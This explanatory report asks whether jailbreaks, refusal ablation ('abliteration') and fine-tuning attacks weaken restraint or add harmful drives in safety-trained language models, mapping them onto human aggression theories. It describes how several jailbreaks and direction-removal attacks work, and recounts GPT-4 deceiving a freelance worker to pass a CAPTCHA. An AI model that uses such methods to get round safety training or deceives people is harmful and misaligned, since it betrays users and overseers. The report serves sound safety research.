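# Do jailbreaks add harmful impulses or disable inhibition in safety-trained language models?

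## How models learn to refuse and how refusal is undone

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained language model to answer a request it would normally refuse. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Safety-trained models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, have been trained further to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. Users began sharing jailbreaks soon after ChatGPT's release in 2022, and researchers have since found that editing a model's internal workings or training it further can have the same result. It is less clear whether these methods remove something that was holding harmful answers back or add a push towards harm that was not there before. Psychologists who study human aggression make a similar distinction between instigation, the provocation that invites an aggressive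 response, and inhibition, which overrides the urge.

### From predicting text to refusing requests

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple computing units connected in layers. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and training adjusts the weights until the model's outputs improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two main stages of training. In pretraining, developers run the network through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months to produce a base model. In post-training, they refine the base model for a particular use.

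A base model does little except continue text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) compares two versions of a small Mistral model. Given an instruction, the base version continued it as if it were the start of a document, while the instruction-tuned version answered it. The difference comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect instructions with good responses and adjust the model's weights to make those responses more probable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback often follows. People rank alternative responses, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and its scores are the reward for training the original model.

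These later stages add less ability than one might expect. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), the network acquires its general capabilities in pretraining, and supervised fine-tuning mostly draws them out and gives them a format. Harmful capabilities also come from pretraining, since a training set of all the available text inevitably includes toxic and biased human writing (*Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, 2026). A base model can write both hateful paragraphs and sonnets because its training data contained many of each.

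Safety training comes on top of this. In its simplest form, developers mix ordinary instructions and answers with harmful prompts paired with refusals, and train the model on both with the same objective, so it learns to refuse in the same way it learns to answer. For a prompt x and a target response made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training lowers −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), which is small when the model gives the target response a high probability. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that a mixture with about 5% refusal pairs is often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts.

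Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, ran the same tests on several open models before and after post-training. On a multilingual test of toxic output, where lower is safer, the base version of Meta's Llama-3.1 scored 48.2 and the finished version 4.4. Olmo-3, Qwen3.5 and Apertus all started above 45 and ended at 7.0 or below. Apertus-v1.5 scored only 7.9 before any instruction tuning, so high toxicity is common in base models but not inevitable. Post-training also increased refusals of harmless prompts. On one benchmark, the original Apertus went from refusing 2.1% of them to refusing 82.6%, though Llama-3.1 rose only to 4.6%.

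Some base models already have a weak form of refusal that safety training can build on. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) put harmful queries to three base models and found that Llama-3-8B refused 48% of them, Qwen-2.5-7B 35% and Mistral-7B 16%. They then searched each network for a small set of units that could produce refusals on its own, found one with under 1% of the parameters, and switched it off. On a second set of harmful requests, refusal almost disappeared, and the share that Llama answered rose from 48% to 91%. Switching off an equal number of random units had much less effect. Neuwinger and colleagues describe base models as hardly refusing, but their refusal figures come from harmless prompts, so the two findings are compatible.

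Developers now use post-training to teach more than refusal. Anthropic (2026) pretrained Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, on large and diverse datasets, then post-trained it towards the values in a document called Claude's constitution. Developers also sometimes make helpful-only models, which follow instructions but are deliberately not trained to refuse harmful ones. This lets evaluators measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) explains how OpenAI made a helpful-only version of GPT-4o by filtering safety-related queries and refusals out of the post-training data, then rewarding the model for answering every query.

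### Activations, directions and steering

Much of the evidence on jailbreaks comes from measurements taken inside a model while it runs. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, the network computes a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand of them, and passes it to the next layer. These lists are the model's internal activations. They depend on the text, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed from one conversation to the next.

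A list of numbers can also describe a point in a space with one dimension per number. Moving in one direction through activation space means changing these numbers in fixed proportions, with some rising and others falling. Many researchers think that models represent concepts, such as sentiment or the language of a text, as directions. To find one, they can take the average activation on texts that have some property and subtract the average on texts that lack it.

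If activations had two numbers instead of thousands, subtracting the average activation for casual messages from the average for business letters, then scaling the result to length one, might give the formality direction (0.6, 0.8). Projecting an activation onto this direction means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products. For the activation (2, 1), that gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. A chattier text might give −1. The projection works as a score for the concept, as *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) also describes.

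A score that rises and falls with formality shows only a correlation. To test whether the direction affects what the model writes, researchers use steering, which means they change the activation and observe the output. Adding three times the direction to the activation (2, 1) gives (3.8, 3.4) and raises the score from 2 to 5. If the direction controls formality, the prose should become more formal. Subtracting the activation's whole projection onto the direction gives (0.8, −0.6), which has a score of zero. This removes the component along the direction and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged.

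Two cautions apply to results of this kind. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) accept in *From Weights to Activations* that concepts may line up with directions only approximately, and not in every layer or model; they rest their case on steering working well enough in practice. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* also reports that even modest changes to an activation's length can noticeably affect fluency and ability while the concept score stays the same. Odd behavior in a steered model may therefore come from the concept or from general damage caused by steering.

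### Three ways to undo refusal

Jailbreak prompts change only the model's input. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) starts from a request that the model refuses, in one mild case a question about which tools would cut down a stop sign, and defines a jailbreak as a modified prompt that gets an on-topic answer to it. The modification might wrap the request in a role or a story, or translate it into another language. The weights stay the same, so the next user who asks the plain question can expect the usual refusal. A jailbreak therefore affects the model only through the activations that its text produces.

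Refusal ablation removes a single direction from a model's activations. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found this direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. They call it the refusal direction because removing it makes models refuse far less. Removing it uses the same subtraction as the formality example. If x is an activation and r is the direction scaled to length one, the new activation is x − (r · x) r, where r · x is the projection. Researchers can apply this while the model runs or build it into the weights, with the same effect. The technique, also called abliteration, requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders have only when a developer has published the weights.

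In a fine-tuning attack, the attacker continues training the model on data that includes compliance with harmful requests until the model stops refusing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), drawing on earlier experiments, reports that this takes very little computing power. The changes to the weights are not confined to the parts of the network that produce refusals, so the results are harder to interpret than those of ablation. A model that answers everything after such training may have lost its restraint, but it may also have changed in other ways.

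### What an attack success rate counts

Researchers usually report an attack's strength as its attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests on which it is judged to have worked. This rate depends heavily on how success is judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three open models and judged the responses in three ways. The crudest was a keyword check, which searches for stock refusal phrases and records a success when it finds none. By this check, translating requests into less widely spoken languages succeeded 96.0% of the time. The rate was 2.7% when judged by another language model, which also rated how specific and convincing the answers were.

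The reason became clear when the team read the final responses from one of the models. Of the 50 responses, 31 had only translated the request back into English. No judge was always the strictest, either. A trained classifier found no successes for a storytelling attack that the rating model counted as successful in 37.3% of cases.

The number of attempts also affects the measured success rate, because a request commonly counts as a success if any one response passes. An attack with a 1% chance per attempt has roughly a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 independent attempts. Nguyen and colleagues also sent Llama 2 each original request a hundred times without a jailbreak. Every request got at least one response without a refusal phrase, and for half of the requests the rating model classified at least one response as a real success, though some of the other outputs were incoherent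 or off topic. Refusal in that model made harmful answers less likely but did not rule them out. Some of an attack's apparent success may therefore come from repeated sampling.

A response that does not refuse can still be useless or harmless. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer as a successful jailbreak, without grading its accuracy. This suited their interest in how attacks get past refusal, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous the answers are. Arditi and colleagues scored refusal phrases and harmful content separately. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that automated judges made larger errors on a test set of ambiguous non-refusals than on one that also contained plain refusals. Each failed answer that a judge counts as a jailbreak inflates the success rate.

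*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a newer form of safety training that teaches models to give whatever safe help they can, with cautions or alternatives, instead of a flat refusal. When such a model doesn't refuse, it may be following its safety training. A model that has stopped refusing may still be bad at the harmful task. In *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, Halloran (2026) compared refusal ablation with a fine-tuning attack on six models and concluded that less refusal is necessary but not sufficient for harmful capability.

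### Harm on request and harm nobody requested

Attack success rates measure harmful compliance, which is harmful help that the user asked for, such as a list of tools for cutting down a stop sign. Unprompted harm is harmful output that the user did not ask for. For example, a user wants help wording an apology to a neighbour, and the model suggests spreading a rumour about the neighbour instead. Some fine-tuned models behave like this in what researchers call emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broad misbehaviour.

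The two cases need different explanations. In the stop-sign case, the user supplied the aim, and ordinary training in following instructions is enough to explain why a model would pursue it once it no longer refuses. Nobody asked the model to hurt the neighbour, so either the attack created that aim or it came from tendencies the model already had.

In this report, a drive is whatever in a model raises the probability of a harmful output before any restraint acts. The word doesn't imply feelings. Restraint is whatever stops a harmful output that the model would otherwise produce. When an attack gets a model to answer the stop-sign question, the cause could be a weaker restraint or a stronger drive, and the attack success rate would be the same in both cases. The question for jailbreak prompts, refusal ablation and fine-tuning attacks is whether they weaken restraint, strengthen a drive, or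 do both.

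## How aggression research separates urges from restraint

People feel violent urges more often than they act on them. For *Self-Regulatory Failure and Intimate Partner Violence Perpetration*, Finkel, DeWall and colleagues (2009) asked people to recall their worst fight with a romantic partner and report which violent acts they had been tempted to commit and which they had carried out. *Self-Control Inhibits Aggression* (DeWall, Finkel and Denson, 2011) reports that 51% remembered an urge to do something like slap or kick, and 21% remembered doing it. Memories of an old fight are a rough measure, and they don't show what stopped the people who felt an urge but didn't act. It may have been self-control, fear, or a partner leaving the room. Several theories of aggression try to explain what comes between the urge and the act. The urge and the restraint in these theories are the human counterparts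 of drive and restraint in a language model.

### Frustration and its rivals

The distinction goes back at least to 1939, when Dollard, Doob and colleagues at Yale University published *Frustration and Aggression*. Its first page stated that aggression always presupposes frustration and that frustration always leads to some form of aggression. Later chapters treated the strength of an instigation separately from the inhibition of aggressive acts, but reviewers focused on the first page. Two years later, the group withdrew half of the first-page statement in *The Frustration-Aggression Hypothesis* (Miller, Sears and colleagues, 1941), conceding that it had failed to distinguish the instigation to aggression from aggression itself.

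In their corrected version, a frustrating situation arouses several instigations at once, and the strongest determines what the person does first. A clerk whose manager cancels his holiday may want to shout at her but also want to keep his job. If the second wish is stronger, he keeps quiet. Social punishment for aggression works by strengthening such rival responses. If keeping quiet repeatedly fails to relieve his frustration, that response weakens, and the urge to shout may become the strongest.

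In this account, the clerk holds back only because another motive is stronger, with no separate mechanism for restraint. Many psychologists still think of self-control this way. *Self-Regulation*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, defines it as settling a conflict between two motives by advancing one over the other.

### The I3 Model and the threshold for acting

The I3 Model (pronounced "I-cubed") treats restraint as a separate factor in aggression. *The I3 Model* (Finkel and Hall, 2017) introduces it with an example from 1947, when the writer Arthur Koestler threw a glass at Jean-Paul Sartre's head. The instigation was that Sartre had just tried to seduce Koestler's wife at the table. The two men had also argued about politics for hours, which probably made Koestler angrier at the attempt than he would otherwise have been. Finkel and Hall call this kind of influence impellance.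 It can come from the situation or from lasting traits, such as a hostile temperament.

Instigation and impellance together produce a proclivity to aggress, the model's term for the urge that inhibition may override. Finkel and Hall suggest that Koestler's drunkenness weakened his inhibition. They also classify self-control, frontal lobe function, and commitment to the relationship with the possible victim as influences on inhibition.

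Inhibition sets the threshold an urge must exceed before a person acts on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insult produces an urge of 4 in an easy-going man and 7 in a hostile one, and that a man lashes out when his urge exceeds 8 if he is sober or 5 if he is drunk. Only the hostile man lashes out, and only when drunk. Without the insult, the urge might be 1 in both men, and neither would lash out even when drunk. Statisticians call this a three-way interaction because the effect of each factor (insult, hostility and drunkenness) depends on the other two.

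Finkel and Hall describe the I3 Model as a metatheory, a set of background assumptions that helps researchers choose questions and build theories. They treat its three processes (instigation, impellance and inhibition) as given, not as claims to be refuted. Experiments can, however, contradict Perfect Storm Theory, which holds that aggression is especially likely and especially intense when instigation and impellance are strong and inhibition is weak. The early papers did not distinguish the model from the theory, and Finkel separated them explicitly only in 2014. If researchers find the predicted three-way interaction, the theory has passed that test, but they may still have assigned one of their variables to the wrong process.

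### Pins in a doll

In one test, *Putting the Brakes on Aggression toward a Romantic Partner*, Slotter, Finkel and colleagues (2012) followed people in relationships for 35 days. They first measured each participant's tendency to retaliate, using statements such as "I think about how to even the score when my partner wrongs me." Every day, participants then reported how provoking their partner had been and how committed they felt to the relationship. The researchers measured aggression by how many pins participants chose to stick into a doll that represented their partner.

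The typical participant used no pins on a typical day. The number was highest when people with strong retaliatory tendencies had a provoking day and felt little commitment, as Perfect Storm Theory predicts. In all four studies in the paper, commitment was associated with less aggression after severe provocation but not after mild provocation. This fits the idea that restraint has little effect when the urge is weak.

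The diary study is a limited test of restraint because it did not manipulate participants' commitment, and a partner's bad behaviour can both provoke them and lower their commitment on the same day. Sticking pins in the doll also hurts no one, and other psychologists have used the same task to measure aggressive inclinations. If the pins measure how much people want to hurt their partner, committed people may use fewer because they feel less of an urge, rather than because they restrain it.

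The evidence that changing commitment changes behaviour is weaker than the evidence that the two are correlated. In 2002 Finkel and others reported that prompting people to think about commitment made them more forgiving. A 2016 replication confirmed that committed people forgive more, but the prompt did not even change how committed participants said they were. On the *Conflict Resolution* publications page of his website, Finkel accepts that the correlation is robust but the effect of the prompt is not. The replication tested forgiveness, so it isn't direct evidence against the diary study.

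### Paroxetine and provoked aggression

A drug trial avoids some of these problems, because the researchers decided who received the supposed inhibitor. In *Serotonin Augmentation Reduces Response to Attack in Aggressive Individuals*, Berman, McCloskey and colleagues (2009) recruited 80 men and women, half with a history of aggression. Each took either 40 mg of paroxetine, an antidepressant that raises serotonin activity in the brain, or a placebo, and neither the participants nor the staff who dealt with them knew which.

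Participants then played a reaction-time game against a fictitious opponent. Before each round, both sides chose an electric shock for the loser. The opponent chose stronger and stronger shocks, ending with one that seemed severe, and the researchers counted how often participants chose severe shocks in return. Paroxetine reduced aggression after provocation in people with a pronounced history of it. Finkel and Hall read this as a second three-way interaction, with the opponent's shocks as instigation, an aggressive disposition as impellance and serotonin as inhibition. They acknowledge that Berman's team didn't design the trial to test their theory.

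A smaller trial supports the same conclusion. Fanning, Berman and colleagues (2014, *Serotonin (5-HT) Augmentation Reduces Provoked Aggression Associated With Primary Psychopathy Traits*) gave 47 people either the same dose of paroxetine or a placebo. People with more primary psychopathy traits, which include callousness, reacted more aggressively to provocation, and paroxetine weakened this link.

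If serotonin strengthens inhibition, lowering it should make people more aggressive. Krämer, Riba and colleagues (2011), in *An fMRI Study on the Role of Serotonin in Reactive Aggression*, lowered it in men by depleting tryptophan, from which the body makes serotonin, and had them play a similar game. Men with low trait aggression became less aggressive, and the researchers detected no effect in men with high trait aggression. Outside these games, dozens of studies have linked impulsive violence to reduced serotonin function, though the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Serotonin and Impulsive Aggression* cautions that the usual measures do not come close to directly observing serotonin activity in the brain. The trials are decent evidence that paroxetine dampens provoked aggression in aggressive people, but much weaker evidence that it does so by strengthening restraint. Berman and colleagues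 set out to test whether serotonin changes the response to provocation, and a weaker response could just as well mean a smaller urge.

### Self-control as a limited supply

The General Aggression Model, a widely used framework from Craig Anderson and Brad Bushman, divides an aggressive episode into stages. A person's traits and the situation affect their feelings, thoughts and arousal. These shape an immediate appraisal of what is happening, which the person may reconsider before acting. The original model gave self-control no special role, so DeWall and colleagues added one. In their version, people need self-control to reconsider, and someone who lacks it acts on the first appraisal even though the urge is no stronger than usual.

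DeWall and colleagues drew on the theory of ego depletion, which treats self-control as a resource that runs down with use. In a 2007 experiment, some participants had to resist a doughnut and others a radish, which takes less effort. An accomplice of the researchers then insulted an essay each participant had written. Participants next decided how much hot sauce this person, who disliked spicy food, would have to eat. Those who had resisted the doughnut served substantially more. In the same series of studies, depletion made no difference when nobody had provoked the participants, and neither anger nor frustration accounted for the results.

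The depleting task raised aggression only where there was an urge to hold back, and apparently did not change the urge. This would be good evidence that restraint is a separate process if the depletion effect were reliable, but it has replicated poorly. Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues (2016) repeated one depletion experiment in 23 laboratories, with more than 2,000 participants, and found an average effect close to zero. Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021) tried two other procedures across 36 laboratories and also found a very small effect.

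Neither project measured aggression, so neither directly tested the hot-sauce result. But that result depends on the assumption that resisting a doughnut depleted people's self-control, which is now doubtful. The same doubt applies to some of the evidence for Perfect Storm Theory. Finkel, DeWall and colleagues (2012), in *Using I³ Theory to Clarify When Dispositional Aggressiveness Predicts Intimate Partner Violence Perpetration*, reported four studies in which aggressive people were especially likely to be violent towards partners when inhibition was weak. In three of those studies, weak inhibition meant depleted self-control.

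Self-control could still restrain aggression even if it isn't a resource that runs out. DeWall and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found a moderate correlation (0.27) between poor self-control and crime. This correlation could reflect weaker restraint or stronger temptations.

### What alcohol does to a drinker

Alcohol is the standard example of disinhibition. The usual explanation is that it impairs the brain's ability to override impulses, so people act on urges they would suppress when sober. On this account, a sober Koestler would have felt the same urge to hit Sartre but would have been less likely to act on it.

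In 1990 the psychologists Claude Steele and Robert Josephs offered a different explanation, which they called alcohol myopia. They proposed that alcohol narrows attention to whatever is most prominent, which in a quarrel is usually the provocation. Reasons to hold back, such as the police, a friend's opinion or tomorrow's regret, tend to be less immediate and take more thought, so a drunk person may not notice them. The person's ability to hold back could be intact but not triggered.

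Both accounts predict more fights among drinkers in an ordinary bar, but their predictions differ when the reason for restraint is the most prominent thing around. If alcohol simply weakens inhibition, a drunk person should still be less restrained than a sober one. If it narrows attention, the drunk person may fix on the warning and become more cautious. MacDonald, Fong and colleagues (2000) tested this with sexual risk by stamping a warning about AIDS on the hands of people entering a bar. Drunk patrons with the stamp reported weaker intentions to have sex without a condom than sober patrons with the same stamp, which is difficult to explain by a general loss of inhibition. However, the study measured stated intentions, which people may not keep later that night.

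Laboratory evidence on aggression is also hard to explain with a single mechanism of restraint. In *Effects of Acute Alcohol Intoxication and Paroxetine on Aggression in Men*, McCloskey, Berman and colleagues (2009) gave 56 men alcohol or a placebo drink, and 20 mg of paroxetine or a placebo pill, before a game with electric shocks. Alcohol increased aggression mainly when provocation was low, and paroxetine reduced it mainly when provocation was high. The researchers had expected paroxetine to weaken alcohol's effect, but the two effects were independent.

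According to Perfect Storm Theory, weak inhibition should matter most under strong provocation, but alcohol had a larger effect when provocation was weaker. This may be because sober men already retaliate so much after severe provocation that alcohol can add little. Two substances can also shift the same threshold in opposite directions without changing each other's effects. The trial therefore does not rule out a shared restraint, but it provides little evidence for one.

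### Restraint that a justification switches off

A sober, rested person with good self-control can also do great harm. The psychologist Albert Bandura explained this with his theory of moral disengagement, which holds that people normally avoid cruelty because they expect to condemn themselves for it. This self-censure works only when they see their actions as a breach of their own standards. They can avoid seeing them that way, without changing those standards, by telling themselves that the cause is worthy, using a sanitised word for the act, pointing to whoever gave the order, playing down the injury, or deciding that the victim deserves it or is less than human.

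Bandura, Underwood and Fromson (1975) tested two of these routes. Participants heard a humanising, neutral or dehumanising description of a group of people, and could then punish the group with electric shocks. Some participants were personally responsible for the punishment and others shared the responsibility. Shared responsibility and dehumanising descriptions both led to harsher punishment, and dehumanisation had the larger effect.

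The title of their paper calls this disinhibition, but a contemptuous description of strangers could also make someone want to hurt them. Bandura himself thought that a moral justification could silence self-censure and also lead people who believe in the cause to take pride in the harm. In the I3 Model's terms, a sentence such as "they had it coming" might both remove an inhibition and add some impellance.

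Moral disengagement also doesn't explain a common kind of violence. In *Intimate Partner Violence*, Finkel and Eckhardt (2011) argue that many people who attack a partner do so despite their views about violence. They don't need to justify the act at the time, because the urge overwhelms a restraint that is still active. A theory of restraint therefore has to allow for at least two kinds of failure. Self-censure may be active but too weak, or it may never be triggered because the person doesn't consider the act wrong.

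### The same act from a stronger urge or a weaker restraint

Finkel and Hall concede that existing research usually cannot distinguish changes in the urge to aggress from changes in restraint. They ask whether retaliatory tendencies increase the urge or make people less inclined to override it, and whether commitment and paroxetine strengthen restraint or reduce the urge. The literature, they write, "does not allow for definitive answers to such questions." They regard this as a limitation of the whole field that the I3 Model has made apparent. They add that many risk factors almost certainly work in more than one way. Someone who believes that aggression is a good way to settle conflicts probably feels a stronger urge and also sees less reason to resist it.

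An observer who sees only the blow can't tell whether the urge rose or the threshold fell, partly because the two changes are arithmetically equivalent. If u is the urge and t is the threshold, a person acts when u − t is greater than zero. Adding 2 to the urge has the same effect on this difference as subtracting 2 from the threshold. In the invented example, the hostile sober man has an urge of 7 and a threshold of 8, so he does nothing. He will lash out if something either raises his urge to 9 or lowers his threshold to 6.

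Varying the provocation is of limited help in telling impellance from inhibition. Researchers could recognise each by its pattern if impellance could only multiply the effect of a provocation and inhibition could only subtract a fixed amount, but the I3 Model allows both to affect behaviour directly and to change the effect of provocation. The diary and paroxetine results therefore support the claim that three kinds of factor combine, but researchers label the factors mostly on the basis of prior theory about what commitment and serotonin do.

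Finkel and Hall suggest borrowing a technique called process dissociation from cognitive psychology. It estimates automatic and controlled reactions separately by comparing situations where they favour the same response with situations where they conflict. Their example is research on racial bias in which participants see a Black or a white face and then say whether the next picture shows a weapon or a tool. If someone automatically tends to answer "weapon" after a Black face, that tendency gives the right answer when the picture shows a weapon, but they need control to answer correctly when it shows a tool.

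Let C be the probability that control determines the response, and A the probability that the automatic reaction produces "weapon" when control fails. After a Black face, the two response rates are:

- "weapon" when the picture shows a weapon: C + (1 − C)A
- "weapon" when the picture shows a tool: (1 − C)A

Subtracting the rate of mistaking tools for weapons from the rate of correctly identifying weapons gives C, the estimate of control. Dividing the tool error rate by 1 − C gives A, the estimate of the automatic reaction. For example, two people might both mistake 40% of the tools for weapons. If the first correctly identifies 90% of the weapons, C is 0.5 and A is 0.8. If the second identifies only 73%, C is about 0.33 and A is about 0.6. The first person has a stronger automatic reaction but also more control, so both make the same proportion of mistakes with tools. In the research that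 Finkel and Hall cite, people who did better on a separate test of executive control, the ability to direct one's own attention and responses, had higher estimates of control but no weaker automatic reactions, as one would expect if executive control is a true inhibitor.

To separate control from the automatic reaction, process dissociation assumes that the two are independent and that the automatic reaction decides the answer only when control fails. It also needs trials in which both favour the same answer. Such trials are easy to set up with pictures of tools and weapons. For aggression, an experimenter would need situations in which a self-controlled person would also choose to hit back, and the urge might not be the same in those situations. Finkel and Hall suggest the method as a way to get better clues, but their example concerns misperception rather than an act of aggression.

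In 1941, Miller and colleagues proposed two more direct tests of whether someone who shows no aggression has a hidden urge toward it. The first is to reduce whatever competes with the urge, such as fear of punishment, and see whether aggression appears. The second is to add a small frustration that earlier experiments have shown is too weak to cause aggression by itself. If the person then becomes aggressive, the new frustration must have added to an existing urge. For example, if aggression appears only when the urge reaches 8, a frustration that adds 4 is too weak alone but strong enough when combined with a hidden urge of 5.

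Both tests depend on changing either the urge or the restraint without affecting the other. But removing the threat of punishment may also lead a person to think aggression is welcome, and a new frustration may reduce patience as well as increase anger. Experimenters can influence people only indirectly, with things like drugs, drinks, food and insults, whereas they can directly alter a language model's internal activations.

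## What each account predicts for a language model

Finkel and Hall present the I3 Model as a framework for behaviour in general, and Finkel has also used it to review research on eating. For a dieter, a cake on the table could be the instigation, hunger the impellance, and a resolution to lose weight the inhibition. Language models also respond to what they encounter, in their case prompts, and safety training stops some of those responses, though they have little else in common with dieters.

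### The request, the disposition and the refusal

A user's request is the closest thing to an instigation for a language model. When a user asks which tools would cut down a stop sign, a model trained to follow instructions would normally name some. A hostile message can also be an instigation, since in human writing one insult often follows another.

Refusal corresponds to inhibition, and dispositions from training correspond to impellance because they determine how strongly a request pulls the model towards a harmful answer. These dispositions include following instructions, continuing a text in whatever way its opening makes likely, and playing a character. For example, a model writing a ruthless gangster's lines may answer questions it would otherwise decline.

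A jailbreak usually keeps the harmful request and changes the text around it, so the instigation stays roughly the same. Under the I3 Model, the added text could strengthen the harmful impulse, as the political argument made Koestler angrier, or weaken inhibition, as the drink may have weakened his restraint.

The mapping is only an analogy, and it is most likely to fail for refusal. Inhibition in the I3 Model overrides an urge, whereas a refusal is a response that the language model learned in the same way as its answers. Refusing may compete with answering rather than override it, as the clerk's wish to keep his job competes with his wish to shout. Even then, a jailbreak could work in two different ways, by strengthening the answer or by weakening the refusal.

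### Harm without intent

*Human Aggression* (Anderson and Bushman, 2002) defines aggression as behaviour directed at another individual with the immediate intent to cause harm. The aggressor must also believe that the act will harm the target and that the target wants to avoid it. This excludes accidents and the pain of dental work, because the dentist believes that the patient accepts the treatment.

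A model that lists tools for cutting down a stop sign does not seem to meet this definition, because it is answering a question and any wish to damage the sign is the user's. A critic could therefore say that theories of aggression do not apply here, and that "disinhibition" wrongly suggests pent-up hostility.

Whether a model intends harm depends partly on its behaviour, which researchers can test. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes that, roughly, an agent intended an outcome if it would have been just as happy with a different action that guaranteed the same outcome. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would have no reason to start the fire if the money were sure to arrive anyway, but he would still start it if the car were sure to burn anyway. He therefore intended to get the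 money but not to destroy the car.

Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) adapt this idea to language models in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*. They change the prompt so that the outcome will happen whatever the model says, then check whether the response changes in meaning. Suppose a user reports a heart attack and GPT-4 recommends calling an ambulance. If it recommends aspirin instead once the user says an ambulance is on the way, it intended for an ambulance to be called. A model that answers at random would also change its response, so they look for consistent changes across many multiple-choice questions.

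In the stop-sign case, the user could add that the sign will come down tomorrow whatever happens. If the model still lists the tools, its answer was not aimed at bringing the sign down. In the apology case, where the model suggests spreading a rumour about a neighbour, the user could say that the whole street already believes the rumour. If the model then drops the suggestion and helps with the apology, that is some evidence that it intended to damage the neighbour's reputation. The evidence is limited because the behavioural definition matches an agent's own reasons only if the agent reliably makes the best choice for its goals as circumstances change, which is a strong assumption for a language model.

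A model can also acquire an intention from a goal someone gives it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) recounts a safety test in which GPT-4 had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block bots, and asked a freelance worker to solve it. When the worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot, the model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was, and then deceived the worker. Anderson and Bushman classify robbery as aggression because the robber intends to harm the victim, even though the ultimate goal is money. By the same reasoning, a model that defrauds someone on a user's instructions might count as aggressive even if it has no drive to harm for its own sake.

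Most harmful compliance probably isn't aggression in the psychologists' sense. But the distinction between drive and restraint is about causes and doesn't require an intention or a feeling. When a parked car rolls downhill, a mechanic can ask whether the brake failed or something pushed the car. Psychologists also separate aggressive acts from the feelings behind them. Noba's *Aggression and Violence*, a textbook chapter, defines aggression as a behaviour and treats angry feelings as something that can make it more likely.

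The objection does rule out inferring hidden hostility when a model answers harmful requests more often after its restraint weakens, since following instructions is enough to explain the answers.

### Four explanations of a harmful answer

When a jailbroken model answers the stop-sign question, the attack may have weakened the model's restraint, as alcohol is usually thought to do in people who become violent when drunk. If so, the model still treats the request as harmful and is no more disposed to answer than before, but refusal no longer overrides that disposition.

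If the attack instead added a drive to harm, the model would tend to produce harmful output even when nobody asked for it. For example, a user who wants help with an apology might also get a harmful suggestion.

It is also possible that the attack strengthened an ordinary drive, such as following instructions or continuing a text. The closest human parallel is obedience. Bandura (1999), in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, describes Stanley Milgram's experiments, where an authority commanded participants to hurt someone and accepted full responsibility for the consequences. People obeyed more when the authority was closer and more legitimate. Bandura sees this as a failure of restraint, since people who blame an authority don't condemn themselves. But he adds that the most effective functionaries also feel a strong duty to their superiors. Because that duty pushes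 them to act, a stronger drive and a weaker restraint may both contribute to obedience.

Finally, the model may not have recognised the harm, so nothing triggered its restraint. For a language model, recognising harm means only that its activations differ between harmful and harmless requests in a way that can lead to refusal. Bandura thinks military training turns ordinary people into fighters without changing their aggressive drives or moral standards. On his account, it redefines killing as something a moral person may do, so soldiers' self-censure stays intact but does not apply. Alcohol myopia would also leave restraint intact but untriggered. A jailbreak might do the same by disguising a request, or by stating it openly with a reason why it is acceptable.

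These explanations can both be true. According to Anderson and Bushman, anger energises behaviour and brings aggressive thoughts to mind, but it also lowers inhibition by giving people a justification for retaliating and sometimes by interfering with their moral reasoning. A single prompt could likewise strengthen a model's drive and weaken its restraint.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

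An early explanation from machine learning partly overlaps with these accounts. In 2023, Wei and colleagues proposed that safety training fails in two ways, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Competing objectives arise because developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and these aims can conflict. An attacker can write a prompt to which any safe response is one that the first two kinds of training strongly discourage. Some attacks ask the model to begin its reply with an innocent-looking opening. The model complies because training penalised refusals of harmless instructions, and it then goes on to answer the harmful request because refusals rarely follow such openings in ordinary text. When Wei and colleagues replaced the opening with a plain greeting, GPT-4's rate of harmful answers to 32 requests fell from 22% to 6%.

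Wei and colleagues attribute the conflict to the training objective. The objective for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, rewarded responses that people preferred but penalised the model for moving too far from the base model's predictions. Training therefore had to trade safety off against behaviour learned in pretraining, and they argue that making models larger would not remove the conflict.

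Attacks that exploit competing objectives mostly fit the third explanation, a stronger drive to help or continue. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a later version of this explanation, in which an inherent "continuation drive" competes with the defences that safety training adds. Attacks that forbid the usual phrases of refusal are harder to place. Wei and colleagues think the model follows this instruction by making the words that begin a refusal less probable. That fits a weaker restraint at least as well as a stronger drive. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) blurs the difference further by describing these attacks as stimulating helpfulness and thereby "relatively weakening" safety constraints. A restraint can become relatively weaker just because the drive against it grows, even if the restraint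 itself doesn't change.

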